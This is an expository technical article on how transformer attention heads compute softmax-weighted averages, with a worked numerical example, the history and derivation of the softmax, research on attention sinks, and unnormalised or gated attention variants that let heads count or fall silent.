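# Attention as averaging, and how transformers represent running means and totals

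## How an attention head works

A transformer is a type of neural network that processes sequences, most often text, and almost all current large language models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. It replaced the step-by-step recurrence of earlier language networks with attention, an operation that lets the computation at one place in a text draw on information from other places. Attention heads perform this operation, and a large model contains hundreds or thousands of them. Each head returns a weighted average of the vectors it reads, not their sum, because the weights add up to one.

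Attention heads produce averages, but some of the things a language model has to track are totals, such as the number of brackets still open in a piece of code or the number of characters already on a line. An average alone does not determine a total. For example, two commas among ten tokens and twenty commas among a hundred both give a mean of 0.2. To keep a count, a model must combine its heads' averages with something else, and the rest of the architecture determines what is available.

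### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists a research model from November 2026 with a vocabulary of 129,280 tokens. Each token in an input has a position, numbered from the left starting at 1. The prefix at a position is every token up to and including that position.

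The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector kept at each position, to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), an early attempt at the AI company Anthropic to reverse-engineer small transformers, did much to popularize the term. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can store different things in different directions. A single number, such as a count, needs only one direction. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative.

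Layers come in pairs, or blocks: an attention layer, then a feed-forward layer. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, give 12 to 96 blocks as a typical range. The feed-forward layer takes the vector $x$ at one position and computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = W_2\,\max(0,\; W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 ,$$

where the matrices $W_1, W_2$ and the vectors $b_1, b_2$ hold learned numbers, the same at every position. Newer models replace the maximum with smoother functions, but the purpose is the same. The bend at zero allows the layer to compute things that no matrix multiplication can. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of hand-built transformer parts, give a simple case: $x - \max(0, x-y)$ is the smaller of two numbers $x$ and $y$.

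The feed-forward layer processes each position separately, and only attention moves information between positions. Jurafsky and Martin make this point about the transformer block, and *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) starts its analysis from it. If the vector at token 50 reflects something about token 3, one or more attention heads carried that information there. After the last block, the model converts the vector at each position into a probability for every possible next token.

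### One head, step by step

Take a single head and a single reading position $t$, and write $x_i$ for the vector the head reads at position $i$. The head has four matrices of learned weights, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, and uses the same four at every position. It starts by computing three shorter vectors at each position:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i .$$

An attention head computes three vectors at each position, called the query, the key and the value. The query at the reading position and the keys at the positions it can read are used only to determine how much attention each position receives. The value is what a position contributes if it receives attention. In the original transformer, all three vectors had 64 dimensions, compared with 512 for the residual stream.

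The head then compares the query at $t$ with the key at each position $i$. The comparison is a dot product (multiply the two vectors component by component and add up the results), which is large when the vectors point the same way. Dividing by the square root of $d_k$, the number of dimensions of the key, gives the attention score:

$$s_{t,i} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}} \;\; \text{if } i \le t, \qquad s_{t,i} = -\infty \;\; \text{if } i > t .$$

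Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps them in a workable range. Vaswani and colleagues noted that if the $d_k$ components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. With 64 dimensions, the standard deviation is 8. They suspected that scores this large push the softmax into a region where its gradients are so small that training barely changes the weights.

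The second case in the formula is the causal mask. A language model learns by predicting the next token at every position of a text at once, and the exercise would be worthless if position $t$ could read the answer at position $t+1$. A score of minus infinity rules that out, because the next step turns it into a weight of exactly zero. That step is the softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their total:

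$$a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(s_{t,i})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(s_{t,j})} .$$

The results are the attention weights. All the weights on the prefix are positive, and for each reading position they sum to one, whatever the scores were. (Usage in the literature is loose, and some papers apply the word "score" to these weights as well.)

The head now combines the values in these proportions, and $W_O$ converts the result back to the size of the residual stream:

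$$r_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad \text{output at } t = W_O\, r_t .$$

Finally, the model adds the head's output to the residual stream at position $t$. The same computation runs in parallel at every other position.

An attention layer contains several heads, eight in the original design. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues described the layer as joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is the same as giving each head its own $W_O$ and adding the outputs, so each head's contribution can be considered separately. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledged that taking a weighted average over positions reduces "effective resolution", and they used multiple heads, each with its own weights, to counteract this.

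Elhage and colleagues also stressed that a head does two separable jobs. The queries and keys determine which positions the information comes from, while the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine which information moves and in which direction of the residual stream it lands. If the attention weights from a run of the model are held fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the vectors it reads, so doubling all of them doubles the output. The head is nonlinear only in how it computes the attention weights.

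### A worked example

Take three tokens with two-dimensional vectors, $x_1 = (1,0)$, $x_2 = (0,1)$ and $x_3 = (1,1)$, and a head with these matrices:

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The last one merely swaps the two components. Multiplying out gives the queries, keys and values.

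| Position | Vector $x$ | Query $q$ | Key $k$ | Value $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 4) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 4) |

At position 3, the dot products of the query (2, 1) with the three keys are 2, 1 and 3. Here $d_k = 2$, so the scores are these numbers divided by 1.414, which gives 1.414, 0.707 and 2.121. Their exponentials are 4.113, 2.028 and 8.342, with a total of 14.483. Dividing each by the total gives the weights 0.284, 0.140 and 0.576. (Without the division by 1.414 they would have been 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665, so the scaling spreads the attention more evenly.) The weighted combination of the values is

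$$0.284\,(2,0) + 0.140\,(0,4) + 0.576\,(2,4) = (1.720,\; 2.864).$$

After $W_O$ swaps the two coordinates, the head's output is (2.864, 1.720). The model adds this to the old vector (1, 1), so the residual stream at position 3 becomes (3.864, 2.720).

At position 2 the query is (1, 1), and its dot products with the first two keys are both 1. Equal scores give equal weights, so the head returns the mean of the values (2, 0) and (0, 4), which is (1, 2). The dot product with the third key is 2, so without the causal mask the third token would get about half of the attention. Position 1 can attend only to itself, so its weight is 1 and the head returns its value unchanged.

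| Reading position $t$ | $a_{t,1}$ | $a_{t,2}$ | $a_{t,3}$ | Combination $r_t$ | Residual stream afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (2, 0) | (1, 2) |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | (1, 2) | (2, 2) |
| 3 | 0.284 | 0.140 | 0.576 | (1.720, 2.864) | (3.864, 2.720) |

The three values sum to (4, 8). This head cannot output that sum at position 3, whatever its queries and keys, because its output is a weighted average of the values and so cannot exceed 2 in the first component or 4 in the second.

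### Layer normalisation, position and the start token

The example leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales a residual stream vector to a standard size each time a layer reads it. The vector $x$ in the formulas for the head and the feed-forward layer is this rescaled copy, while the stream itself keeps its original size and receives the layer's output. The original transformer normalised after each layer instead, but Jurafsky and Martin report that normalising beforehand works better. One common version, given in *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), divides $x$ by the square root of the mean of its squared components, so the vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.849, 1.131). An older version first subtracts the mean of the components, and both versions usually include a learned rescaling. A layer therefore receives a vector's direction but not its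 length, so it can use a count only if the count changes the proportions between components.

The formulas for scores and weights don't use word order. If the first two tokens of the example change places, their keys and values move with them, and the result at position 3 is the same. Transformers therefore need a separate source of position information. Vaswani and colleagues added to each embedding a vector of sine and cosine values that depends on the position, and they found that learned position vectors worked about as well. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* describes how models have since moved to rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position, so that the score depends on the distance between two tokens. Elhage and colleagues note that rotary encoding puts no position information into the residual stream. A feed-forward layer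 in such a model can therefore use a count of the tokens so far only if an earlier attention layer has produced a trace of it.

Many models also place a start token, a special token that represents no text, at the beginning of every input. Peng and colleagues report that the Llama and Mistral models do this, while Qwen and Pythia do not. Under the causal mask, the first position attends only to itself, so at each layer the start token's residual stream is the same for every input. Every head can therefore attend to a position whose content never changes. In their small models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that search the prefix for an earlier copy of the current token. When there is no such copy, these heads attend mostly to the start token and contribute almost nothing.

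## Why attention weights sum to one

Attention weights sum to one because the softmax divides by the total, as described above. Why designers chose that division is a historical question, and whether a transformer needs it is a question for proofs and experiments. Attention in general does not require it. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) defines an attention layer using a "weight normalizer", a function that turns a list of scores into a list of weights, and includes the softmax as one of several such functions.

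### From word alignment to softmax

Softmax attention weights are older than the transformer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, wanted to improve translation networks that encoded a whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector, which they suspected was a bottleneck. Their network kept one vector, called an annotation, for each source word and computed a new weighted sum of the annotations for each word of the translation. A small feed-forward network scored the annotations, and a softmax turned the scores into weights.

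"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" interprets the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ as the probability that output word $i$ is a translation of source word $j$. The weighted sum is then an expected value, an "expected annotation" over all possible alignments. Under this interpretation the weights must sum to one, because they are probabilities over a complete set of exclusive alternatives. The network that used them scored 26.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 17.82 for a comparable network that used a single fixed vector.

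Spreading the weight over several words had two further advantages for translation. It kept the whole computation differentiable, so the alignment could be learned together with everything else. It also handled cases in which no single source word is enough. For example, translating "the man" as "l'homme" requires both "the" and "man", because the French article depends on the noun. Bahdanau and colleagues also counted it as a benefit that their method did not need the [NULL] label that older systems used for words with no counterpart in the other language. Lacking that label matters little in translation, since most words have some counterpart. In a language model, however, the prefix often contains nothing relevant to a head, and trained models learn something like the [NULL] label.

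Vaswani and colleagues kept the softmax when they built the transformer. They replaced the scoring network with the scaled dot product, which is much faster in practice, and described the softmax simply as the step used "to obtain the weights on the values". Other researchers soon questioned whether more weight on one position should mean less on the others. *Hyperbolic Attention Networks* (2018) includes experiments with independent sigmoid weights, on the grounds that in tasks such as answering questions about an image, attention to one object need not reduce attention to another.

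### What the softmax maximises

There is also a derivation that does not depend on translation. Suppose a head should favour positions with high scores but should not commit to one position more than the scores justify. Entropy, $-\sum_i a_i \log a_i$, measures how spread out the weights are: it is zero when one position has all the weight and largest when all positions share it equally. The head then solves

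$$\max_a \; \sum_i a_i s_i \;-\; \sum_i a_i \log a_i \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i a_i = 1 .$$

The first term is the average score. To handle the constraint, subtract $\lambda\left(\sum_i a_i - 1\right)$ and set the derivative with respect to each $a_i$ to zero:

$$s_i - \log a_i - 1 - \lambda = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a_i = e^{s_i}\, e^{-1-\lambda} .$$

The factor $e^{-1-\lambda}$ is the same for every position, and the constraint that the weights sum to one fixes it at $1/\sum_j e^{s_j}$. The result is the softmax, which is the only maximum because the objective is strictly concave.

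In the worked example above, position 3 had scores of 1.414, 0.707 and 2.121. Its softmax weights give an average score of 1.722 and an entropy of 0.951, for a total of 2.673. The total is only 2.121 with all the weight on the third token, and 2.513 with equal weights. Multiplying the entropy term by a number $T$ changes $e^{s_i}$ to $e^{s_i/T}$ in the softmax. Dividing the dot products by $\sqrt{d_k}$ therefore gives the same weights as leaving them undivided and multiplying the entropy term by $\sqrt{d_k}$, which is 8 in the original transformer.

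The derivation explains the exponential, but it assumes that the weights sum to one. Without that constraint, the same maximisation gives $a_i = e^{s_i - 1}$, and the weights have no fixed total. The argument therefore supports using the softmax only if we already want an average.

One consequence of the division matters for everything that follows. Add the same constant $c$ to all the scores and nothing changes:

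$$\frac{e^{s_i + c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{s_i}}{e^c \sum_j e^{s_j}} = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} .$$

If every score in the example dropped by 100, the weights would still be 0.284, 0.140 and 0.576. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so no choice of scores can give every position in the prefix a weight of zero.

Statisticians know the same formula as Nadaraya–Watson kernel regression, after two authors who published it independently in 1964. Given data points $k_i$ with observed responses $v_i$, the method estimates the response at a new point $q$ as

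$$\hat v(q) = \frac{\sum_i K(q, k_i)\, v_i}{\sum_j K(q, k_j)} ,$$

where the kernel $K$ measures similarity. With $K(q,k) = \exp(q \cdot k/\sqrt{d_k})$ this is exactly an attention head, with keys as data points and values as responses. The more usual Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\lVert q-k\rVert^2/2\sqrt{d_k})$, differs from it only by one factor that depends on $q$ and another that depends on $k$. The factor in $q$ is common to all positions and cancels, and the factor in $k$ cancels too if all the keys have the same length. In regression the denominator has an obvious purpose, since a method that estimates a response of 5 from data that are all 5 needs weights that total one. The estimator also shares the softmax's weakness. Far from all the data, it still returns an average of the observed responses, because the division removes any trace of how small the kernel values were.

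### What normalising buys and what it costs

The main benefit is a bound on the size of the output. A weighted average of vectors cannot be longer than the longest of them, so

$$\lVert r_t \rVert \;\le\; \sum_i a_{t,i} \lVert v_i \rVert \;\le\; \max_i \lVert v_i \rVert ,$$

whether the prefix has ten tokens or a hundred thousand. A plain sum has no such limit. A hundred thousand similar value vectors, each with weight one, add up to a vector a hundred thousand times as long, and after layer normalisation the next layer would see little else in the residual stream.

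The bound limits the size of the output but not its sensitivity to small changes in the input. In *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024) compared the worst-case sensitivity of softmax and unnormalised sigmoid attention when no input vector is longer than $R$. For sigmoid attention, it grows like $R^2$. For softmax, earlier work had constructed inputs where it grows at least like $R^2 e^{cR^2}$ for some positive constant $c$. Ramapuram and colleagues add that the sensitivity for typical inputs is probably far lower than either worst case.

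This constraint becomes a problem when no token in the prefix is relevant to a head. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) calls this a "forced choice" because the weights must total one even when every option deserves negligible weight. A softmax head can produce an output near zero only if the value vectors cancel in the average, which is hard to arrange for arbitrary text, or if nearly all the weight goes to a position whose value vector is close to zero.

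Trained models often give much of their attention to a position that contributes little content, called an attention sink. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) introduced the name, although papers from 2019 had already described the pattern as "null attention" or a "no-op". The sink is usually the first token. Barbero and colleagues counted the heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 models that give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average. This was true of 46% of the 1,024 heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% of the 16,128 heads in the 405-billion model.

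Measurements inside the models fit the idea that the first token is a place to put unwanted weight. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's key and value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. The first token still gets high scores because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries. Because its value is short, a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to the start token otherwise. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token has the shortest, so the head behaves like an if-else statement whose "else" branch does nothing.

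The model needs the sink even though the sink has no content. Systems that process very long texts sometimes discard the oldest tokens to save memory, and performance collapses if the sink is discarded with them. Because the softmax makes the remaining weights sum to one, removing a sink that held 0.8 of the weight multiplies every other weight by five. A head that had been writing almost nothing then writes a strong signal from tokens that previously had little weight. Keeping a few initial tokens along with the most recent ones avoids the problem.

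### Are sinks necessary?

Sinks could be common in softmax models without being necessary, since training might favour them for other reasons. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that they are unavoidable on one kind of task. Each input has a start token, one trigger token at a random position, and ordinary tokens whose contents are random numbers. At the trigger, the model must output the mean of all tokens so far except the start token, and everywhere else it must output zero. The task imitates heads that act on a signal and are otherwise inactive, like the apostrophe head.

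The theorem is about a single softmax attention layer. As the layer's worst-case error goes to zero, the weight on the start token goes to one at every position other than the trigger, with probability as close to one as desired. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the head leaves a noticeable weight on some ordinary token at a position where the output should be zero. The head's value matrix must then send that token's vector to nearly zero. The head uses the same matrix at the trigger, so the token cannot contribute properly to the mean there. If two such tokens differ in a single number and each is placed in an otherwise identical short sequence, the correct means at the trigger differ, but the model's outputs are almost the same, so at least one of them is wrong.

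Ran-Milo then replaced the softmax with the ReLU function, $\max(0, s)$, divided by the number of tokens being averaged. One such layer solves the task exactly with no weight on the start token, because all its weights can be zero at once. When trained on sequences of 16 tokens, softmax models put nearly all their weight on the start token at positions away from the trigger, while ReLU models reached similar accuracy without a sink. The proof also extends beyond the softmax to any weights whose total stays above a fixed positive number and in which adding a token never raises the weight on the others.

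How far the result reaches depends on what else the model contains. For several layers, the theorem guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position, and it concerns stacks of attention layers without feed-forward layers between them. A feed-forward layer could do the switching instead. Suppose the contents lie between −1 and 1, $m$ is one component of a running mean that a head computes at every position, and $g$ is 1 at the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Then

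$$\max(0,\; m + 2g - 1) \;-\; \max(0,\; 2g - 1)$$

equals $m$ at the trigger and zero everywhere else, and the same layer can subtract the unwanted mean from the residual stream. A full transformer therefore has a way to solve this task without a sink. The theorem shows that a softmax head cannot fall silent by itself without one, which is a narrower claim, though a relevant one for a network with thousands of heads and limited room in its feed-forward layers.

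*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, April 2026) traces how the smallest version of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter OpenAI model from 2019, builds its attention sink, using 300 inputs of 40 tokens each. GPT-2 adds a learned constant vector, the query bias, to every query. The dot product of this bias with a key raises or lowers the score of that key's position by the same amount for every query. The first position gets an unusually large boost because the first feed-forward layer converts its position vector into a few extremely large components, and the key matrices pick out exactly those components.

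To test this explanation, researchers altered one part of the model at a time and measured how much attention weight later tokens placed on the first position.

| Change to GPT-2 | Average weight on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Query bias set to zero | 0.251 |
| First position's vector replaced by the second's | 0.017 |
| First token's embedding set to zero | 0.561 |
| Three key-matrix columns for the large components set to zero | 0.367 |
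| Three random key-matrix columns set to zero | 0.563 |

The sink in GPT-2 thus depends on the position and hardly at all on which token is there. The mechanism is also specific to GPT-2, since other models have sinks without a query bias, without feed-forward layers, or without any position encoding. Ran-Milo and colleagues take this as a sign that sinks meet some general computational need, which training satisfies with whatever parts are available, but they don't say what that need is.

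### Sinks as protection against over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues propose that attention sinks serve a different need, which is to slow the mixing of information between positions. Every attention layer does some of this mixing, and repeated averaging makes the vectors at different positions more alike. In a simplified network of only attention layers, the vectors converge to a common average as depth grows. Longer contexts add to the effect. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks slow the mixing by switching many heads off.

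They tested the idea on Gemma 7B by changing one word of a prompt, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracking how far the change spread to the vectors at other positions. It spread much further without the start token. The theory also predicts stronger sinks in models with more layers and longer contexts. The Llama figures fit this prediction, as do the results of a more controlled experiment with models of about 120 million parameters, each trained on 5 billion tokens. Models trained on contexts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, and sinks became more common as the training context grew, while the losses stayed comparable.

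The context-length experiment is the best evidence for this account. A theory based only on silent heads does not obviously predict its result, since models with short contexts presumably also have heads that are only sometimes useful. The Gemma experiment is weaker evidence. In a small model that Barbero and colleagues trained with the start token always first, removing the token at test time cut the share of sink heads from 91% to almost zero, but it also raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Such a model is broken in many ways, and a change to one word might spread further for reasons unrelated to mixing. The comparison between Llama models is also confounded, because depth, number of heads and size all change together.

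Over-mixing cannot explain Ran-Milo's results in turn, because a single layer that reads 16 tokens has no repeated mixing to avoid and still forms a sink. The accounts are compatible, though. Both treat the sink as an off switch. They disagree about why a head should be off: because its particular signal is absent, or because the network as a whole is better off with less mixing. Models that have some other off switch help to separate the sink from the purpose it serves. (Some small trained models also use the start token in the scores themselves, as a threshold against which other tokens compete, and it has a separate use in counting.)

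### Attention without the constraint

A transformer can work without weights that sum to one. Ramapuram and colleagues proved that transformers with sigmoid attention, like those with softmax attention, can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences that treats the positions alike. Their proof needs four heads per layer, while the softmax proof needs two. In practice, it is difficult to let the total weight vary without making the output grow with the length of the text, and the main proposals differ in how they do this. In the table, $n$ is the number of positions the head reads.

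| Variant | Weight on position $i$ | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | $e^{s_i} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$ | Always 1 |
| Softmax with 1 added | $e^{s_i} / (1 + \sum_j e^{s_j})$ | Between 0 and 1 |
| ReLU | $\max(0, s_i) / n$ | Zero or more |
| Sigmoid with bias $-\log n$ | $e^{s_i} / (e^{s_i} + n)$ | Between 0 and $n$ |
| Softpick | $\max(0, e^{s_i} - 1) / \sum_j \lvert e^{s_j} - 1 \rvert$ | Between 0 and 1 |
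| Gated softmax | Same as softmax | Always 1, but a gate then shrinks the output |

Sigmoid attention passes each score separately through the function $1/(1+e^{-s})$, so raising one weight does not lower the others. In its simplest form it trains badly. Most scores start near zero, which gives weights near 0.5, so the weights over 4,096 tokens total about 2,048. Ramapuram and colleagues identified the resulting large outputs as the main problem and fixed it by subtracting $\log n$ from every score, where $n$ is the number of tokens. A score of zero then gives a weight of $1/(n+1)$, so the weights initially total close to one. With an extra normalisation step on the attention output, their 7-billion-parameter sigmoid model averaged 59.6% on a set of English benchmarks, against 59.0% for softmax, and trained 1.13 times as fast.

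ReLU attention has the same problem in a simpler form. Ran-Milo notes that writing the input twice in a row leaves the mean unchanged but doubles a ReLU head's output, so the version that solves the averaging task divides by the number of tokens. In the Apple experiments, ReLU weights did about as well as the others on images with two stabilising techniques, but they were unstable in speech recognition.

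The speech experiments also show that sigmoid attention can do poorly on long recordings when nothing adjusts for length. A sigmoid model with rotary position encoding and a learned bias, trained on recordings that averaged 10 to 15 seconds, got 21.8% of words wrong on recordings longer than 30 seconds, compared with 9.5% for softmax. Dividing explicitly by length lowered the error to 14.9% but gave slightly worse results on short recordings. With the bias of $-\log n$, the error on the long recordings was 8.6%.

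Without the constraint that weights sum to one, a head could count commas by giving each comma weight one and every other token weight zero, with no further scaling. Dividing by the length $n$ makes the same head output the fraction of tokens that are commas, which is an average instead of a total.

Linear attention runs faster by replacing the exponential of the dot product with a product of separate functions of the query and the key, $\phi(q_t) \cdot \phi(k_i)$. The query then factors out of the sum over positions, so the model can keep one running matrix, $\sum_i \phi(k_i) v_i^\top$, and update it as each token arrives instead of going back over the prefix. The version that Katharopoulos and colleagues published in 2020 still divides by the total of the scores, so its weights sum to one. Without that division, the result is a sum that can grow with the text. Several later linear designs,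 including Gated Delta Networks, use gates to control what passes through.

*Softpick* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2025) allows weights of exactly zero and removes sinks completely by the usual measure. It matched softmax in a model with 340 million parameters, but at 1.8 billion it scored 62.0% on a set of easy science questions, against 67.2% for softmax. The paper gives two explanations. The first is again about length. Irrelevant tokens with negative scores get no weight, but each still adds as much as 1 to the denominator, so a single relevant token with a score of 3 has a weight of 0.66 alongside ten such tokens and 0.02 alongside a thousand. The second is that some heads die during training. About 21% of the heads in the larger model still produced essentially no output at the end of training, against 9% in the smaller one.

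The mildest changes keep the softmax but let the weights on the text sum to less than one. In 2023, Evan Miller suggested adding 1 to the denominator, which is the same as placing a token with an all-zero key and value before the text, since $e^0 = 1$. The weights then depend on the absolute level of the scores, so three positions with scores of zero share a total weight of 0.75, while three with scores of −5 share 0.02. In the 160-million-parameter models of *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, this change reduced the reliance on the first tokens but did not eliminate it. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use a variant with a learned constant, reportedly because it makes training more stable.

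Gated attention has the strongest results so far. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team, compared more than 30 variants in models of up to 15 billion parameters. The best one leaves the softmax alone and multiplies the result by a gate computed at the reading position:

$$r_t' = r_t \odot \sigma(W_g x_t) ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $W_g$ is a learned matrix and $\odot$ multiplies component by component. In the 15-billion-parameter model, the gate raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 58.8% to 60.8%, and the share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. The details fit the idea of an off switch well. When Qiu and colleagues restricted the gate to values between 0.5 and 1, so that it could never close, the first token kept 45.1% of the attention. With a gate that could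 close but did not depend on the input, it kept 36.4%.

These models also bear on the claim by Barbero and colleagues that sinks are necessary for learning from long contexts. After an extension to contexts of 128,000 tokens, four times the length used in training, the gated model scored 58.8% on a long-context benchmark and the ordinary one 31.7%. Before the extension, the two had scored similarly at every length up to 32,000 tokens. The extension hurt the ordinary model far more even within that range. At 32,000 tokens, its score fell from 79.5% to 37.9%, while the gated model's fell from 79.8% to 72.9%. Good long-context performance evidently does not require sinks. It may still require a limit on mixing, which the gate, like sinks, provides by shrinking what each head adds to the residual stream. The gate does not turn the head into a counter, however, because the weights still sum to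 one and the gate only multiplies each component of the resulting average by a number between zero and one.

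## When a head's output is an average and when it is a copy

A softmax head computes a weighted average $r_t$ of the value vectors it reads. This is a convex combination, because the weights are never negative and sum to one. The possible results fill the smallest convex region that contains all the value vectors, which is a line segment for two vectors and a triangle for three. In every coordinate, and along any other direction, $r_t$ lies between the smallest and largest values that the head reads.

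The region of possible outputs is usually smaller than the box set by the coordinate limits. In the worked example above, the values at position 3 were (2, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 4). The point (0.5, 0.5) is within the limits in both coordinates but lies outside the triangle, so no choice of queries and keys can produce it. The zero vector is also outside, so this head cannot output zero without an attention sink. Because the output matrix $W_O$ is linear, $W_O r_t$ is the average of the vectors $W_O v_i$ with the same weights.

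### What the weights leave out

A head averages value vectors, not the tokens' own vectors. The learned matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ can stretch a vector, rotate it or reverse its sign, so a head can subtract from the residual stream or write a vector much larger than any it read there. In the example, no vector in the residual stream had a component above 1, yet the head's result at position 3 was (1.720, 2.864).

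How much a token contributes to a head's output depends on the length of its transformed value as well as its weight. A token with weight 0.9 and a transformed value of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09, while one with weight 0.1 and a transformed value of length 5 adds a vector of length 0.5. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert a_{t,i} W_O v_i \rVert$. The paper applies this measure to BERT, an early Google language model that reads text in both directions, using 992 Wikipedia passages of about 122 tokens each. Within a typical head, the lengths of the transformed values had a standard deviation of 22% of their mean. In the most variable head, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

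BERT's heads put large weights on [SEP], a token that marks the end of a passage, but its contribution was small when measured by length, as with the attention sinks described above. The more weight a head gave [SEP], the shorter its transformed vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), whereas for ordinary tokens weight and length were almost unrelated (−0.06). BERT also seems to discount common words through their values. Rarer words had longer transformed vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but a word's frequency had almost no relation to its weight. In a German-to-English translation model, the lengths recovered word alignments more accurately than the weights did, which is evidence against reading each weight directly as an alignment probability, as Bahdanau and colleagues had.

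A head can select tokens through its values as well as its attention weights. For example, if a head attends equally to every token in the prefix and its values are zero for everything except commas, it outputs the comma's value multiplied by the share of commas in the prefix.

The averaging property also holds only within a single head. A layer sums its heads' outputs, so the attention weights of eight heads total eight. If two heads copy the same value of 3, the layer outputs 6. If one head averages a quantity over some tokens and another averages its negative over other tokens, the layer outputs the difference between two means. The model then adds the layer's output to the old vector, and layer normalisation rescales the sum, so the next layer's input is not an average of this layer's input.

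*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) measures how much these later steps matter. It splits the vector at each position after an attention block into a part from other tokens and a part from the position's own token, then divides the length of the first part by the sum of the two lengths. In the base version of BERT, the share from other tokens was 97.1% when measured by attention weights alone. It fell to 85.2% when measured by vector lengths, to 22.3% when the vector from before the block was included, and to 18.8% when layer normalisation was included too. For RoBERTa, a similar model, the final figure was 16.2%. Both models fill in missing words and normalise after the addition, so the numbers may not carry over to models that predict the next token. The share of length also doesn't measure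 importance, since a running mean could occupy a single direction of the residual stream, add almost nothing to the vector's length, and still determine what a later layer does.

### From a plain mean to a copy

The distinction between averaging and copying is one of degree. Suppose that $k$ of the $n$ tokens in the prefix match a head's query and that each match scores $d$ higher than the other tokens, which all have the same score. Since only differences between scores matter, we can set the lower score to zero. Each match then has the weight

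$$a = \frac{e^d}{k\,e^d + n - k} .$$

When $d = 0$, attention is uniform, with weight $1/n$ on each token, and the head returns the mean of all the values. As $d$ grows, the weight of each match approaches $1/k$ and that of every other token approaches zero, so the head returns a selective mean over the matches. If there is only one match, a large $d$ puts nearly all the weight on that token, and the head returns a copy of its value. The copy is partial, because a value vector has fewer dimensions than the residual stream. The table shows the total weight on the matches in a prefix of 100 tokens.

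| Lead $d$ | 10 matches | 1 match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.996 |

Theorists often work with an idealised version of attention in which any lead in score is effectively infinite. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, defines average-hard attention as the limit of the softmax when the scores are divided by a number $\tau$ that shrinks to zero. All the weight goes to the position with the highest score, or is split equally among the positions tied for it. Scores of 3, 3 and 1 give weights of ½, ½ and 0, compared with 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06 under the softmax. The plain mean, the selective mean and the copy are then the same operation, an average over the top-scoring positions, which include every position for the plain mean, some for the selective mean and one for the copy. This version is convenient because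 it needs only ordinary arithmetic and comparisons, not exponentials.

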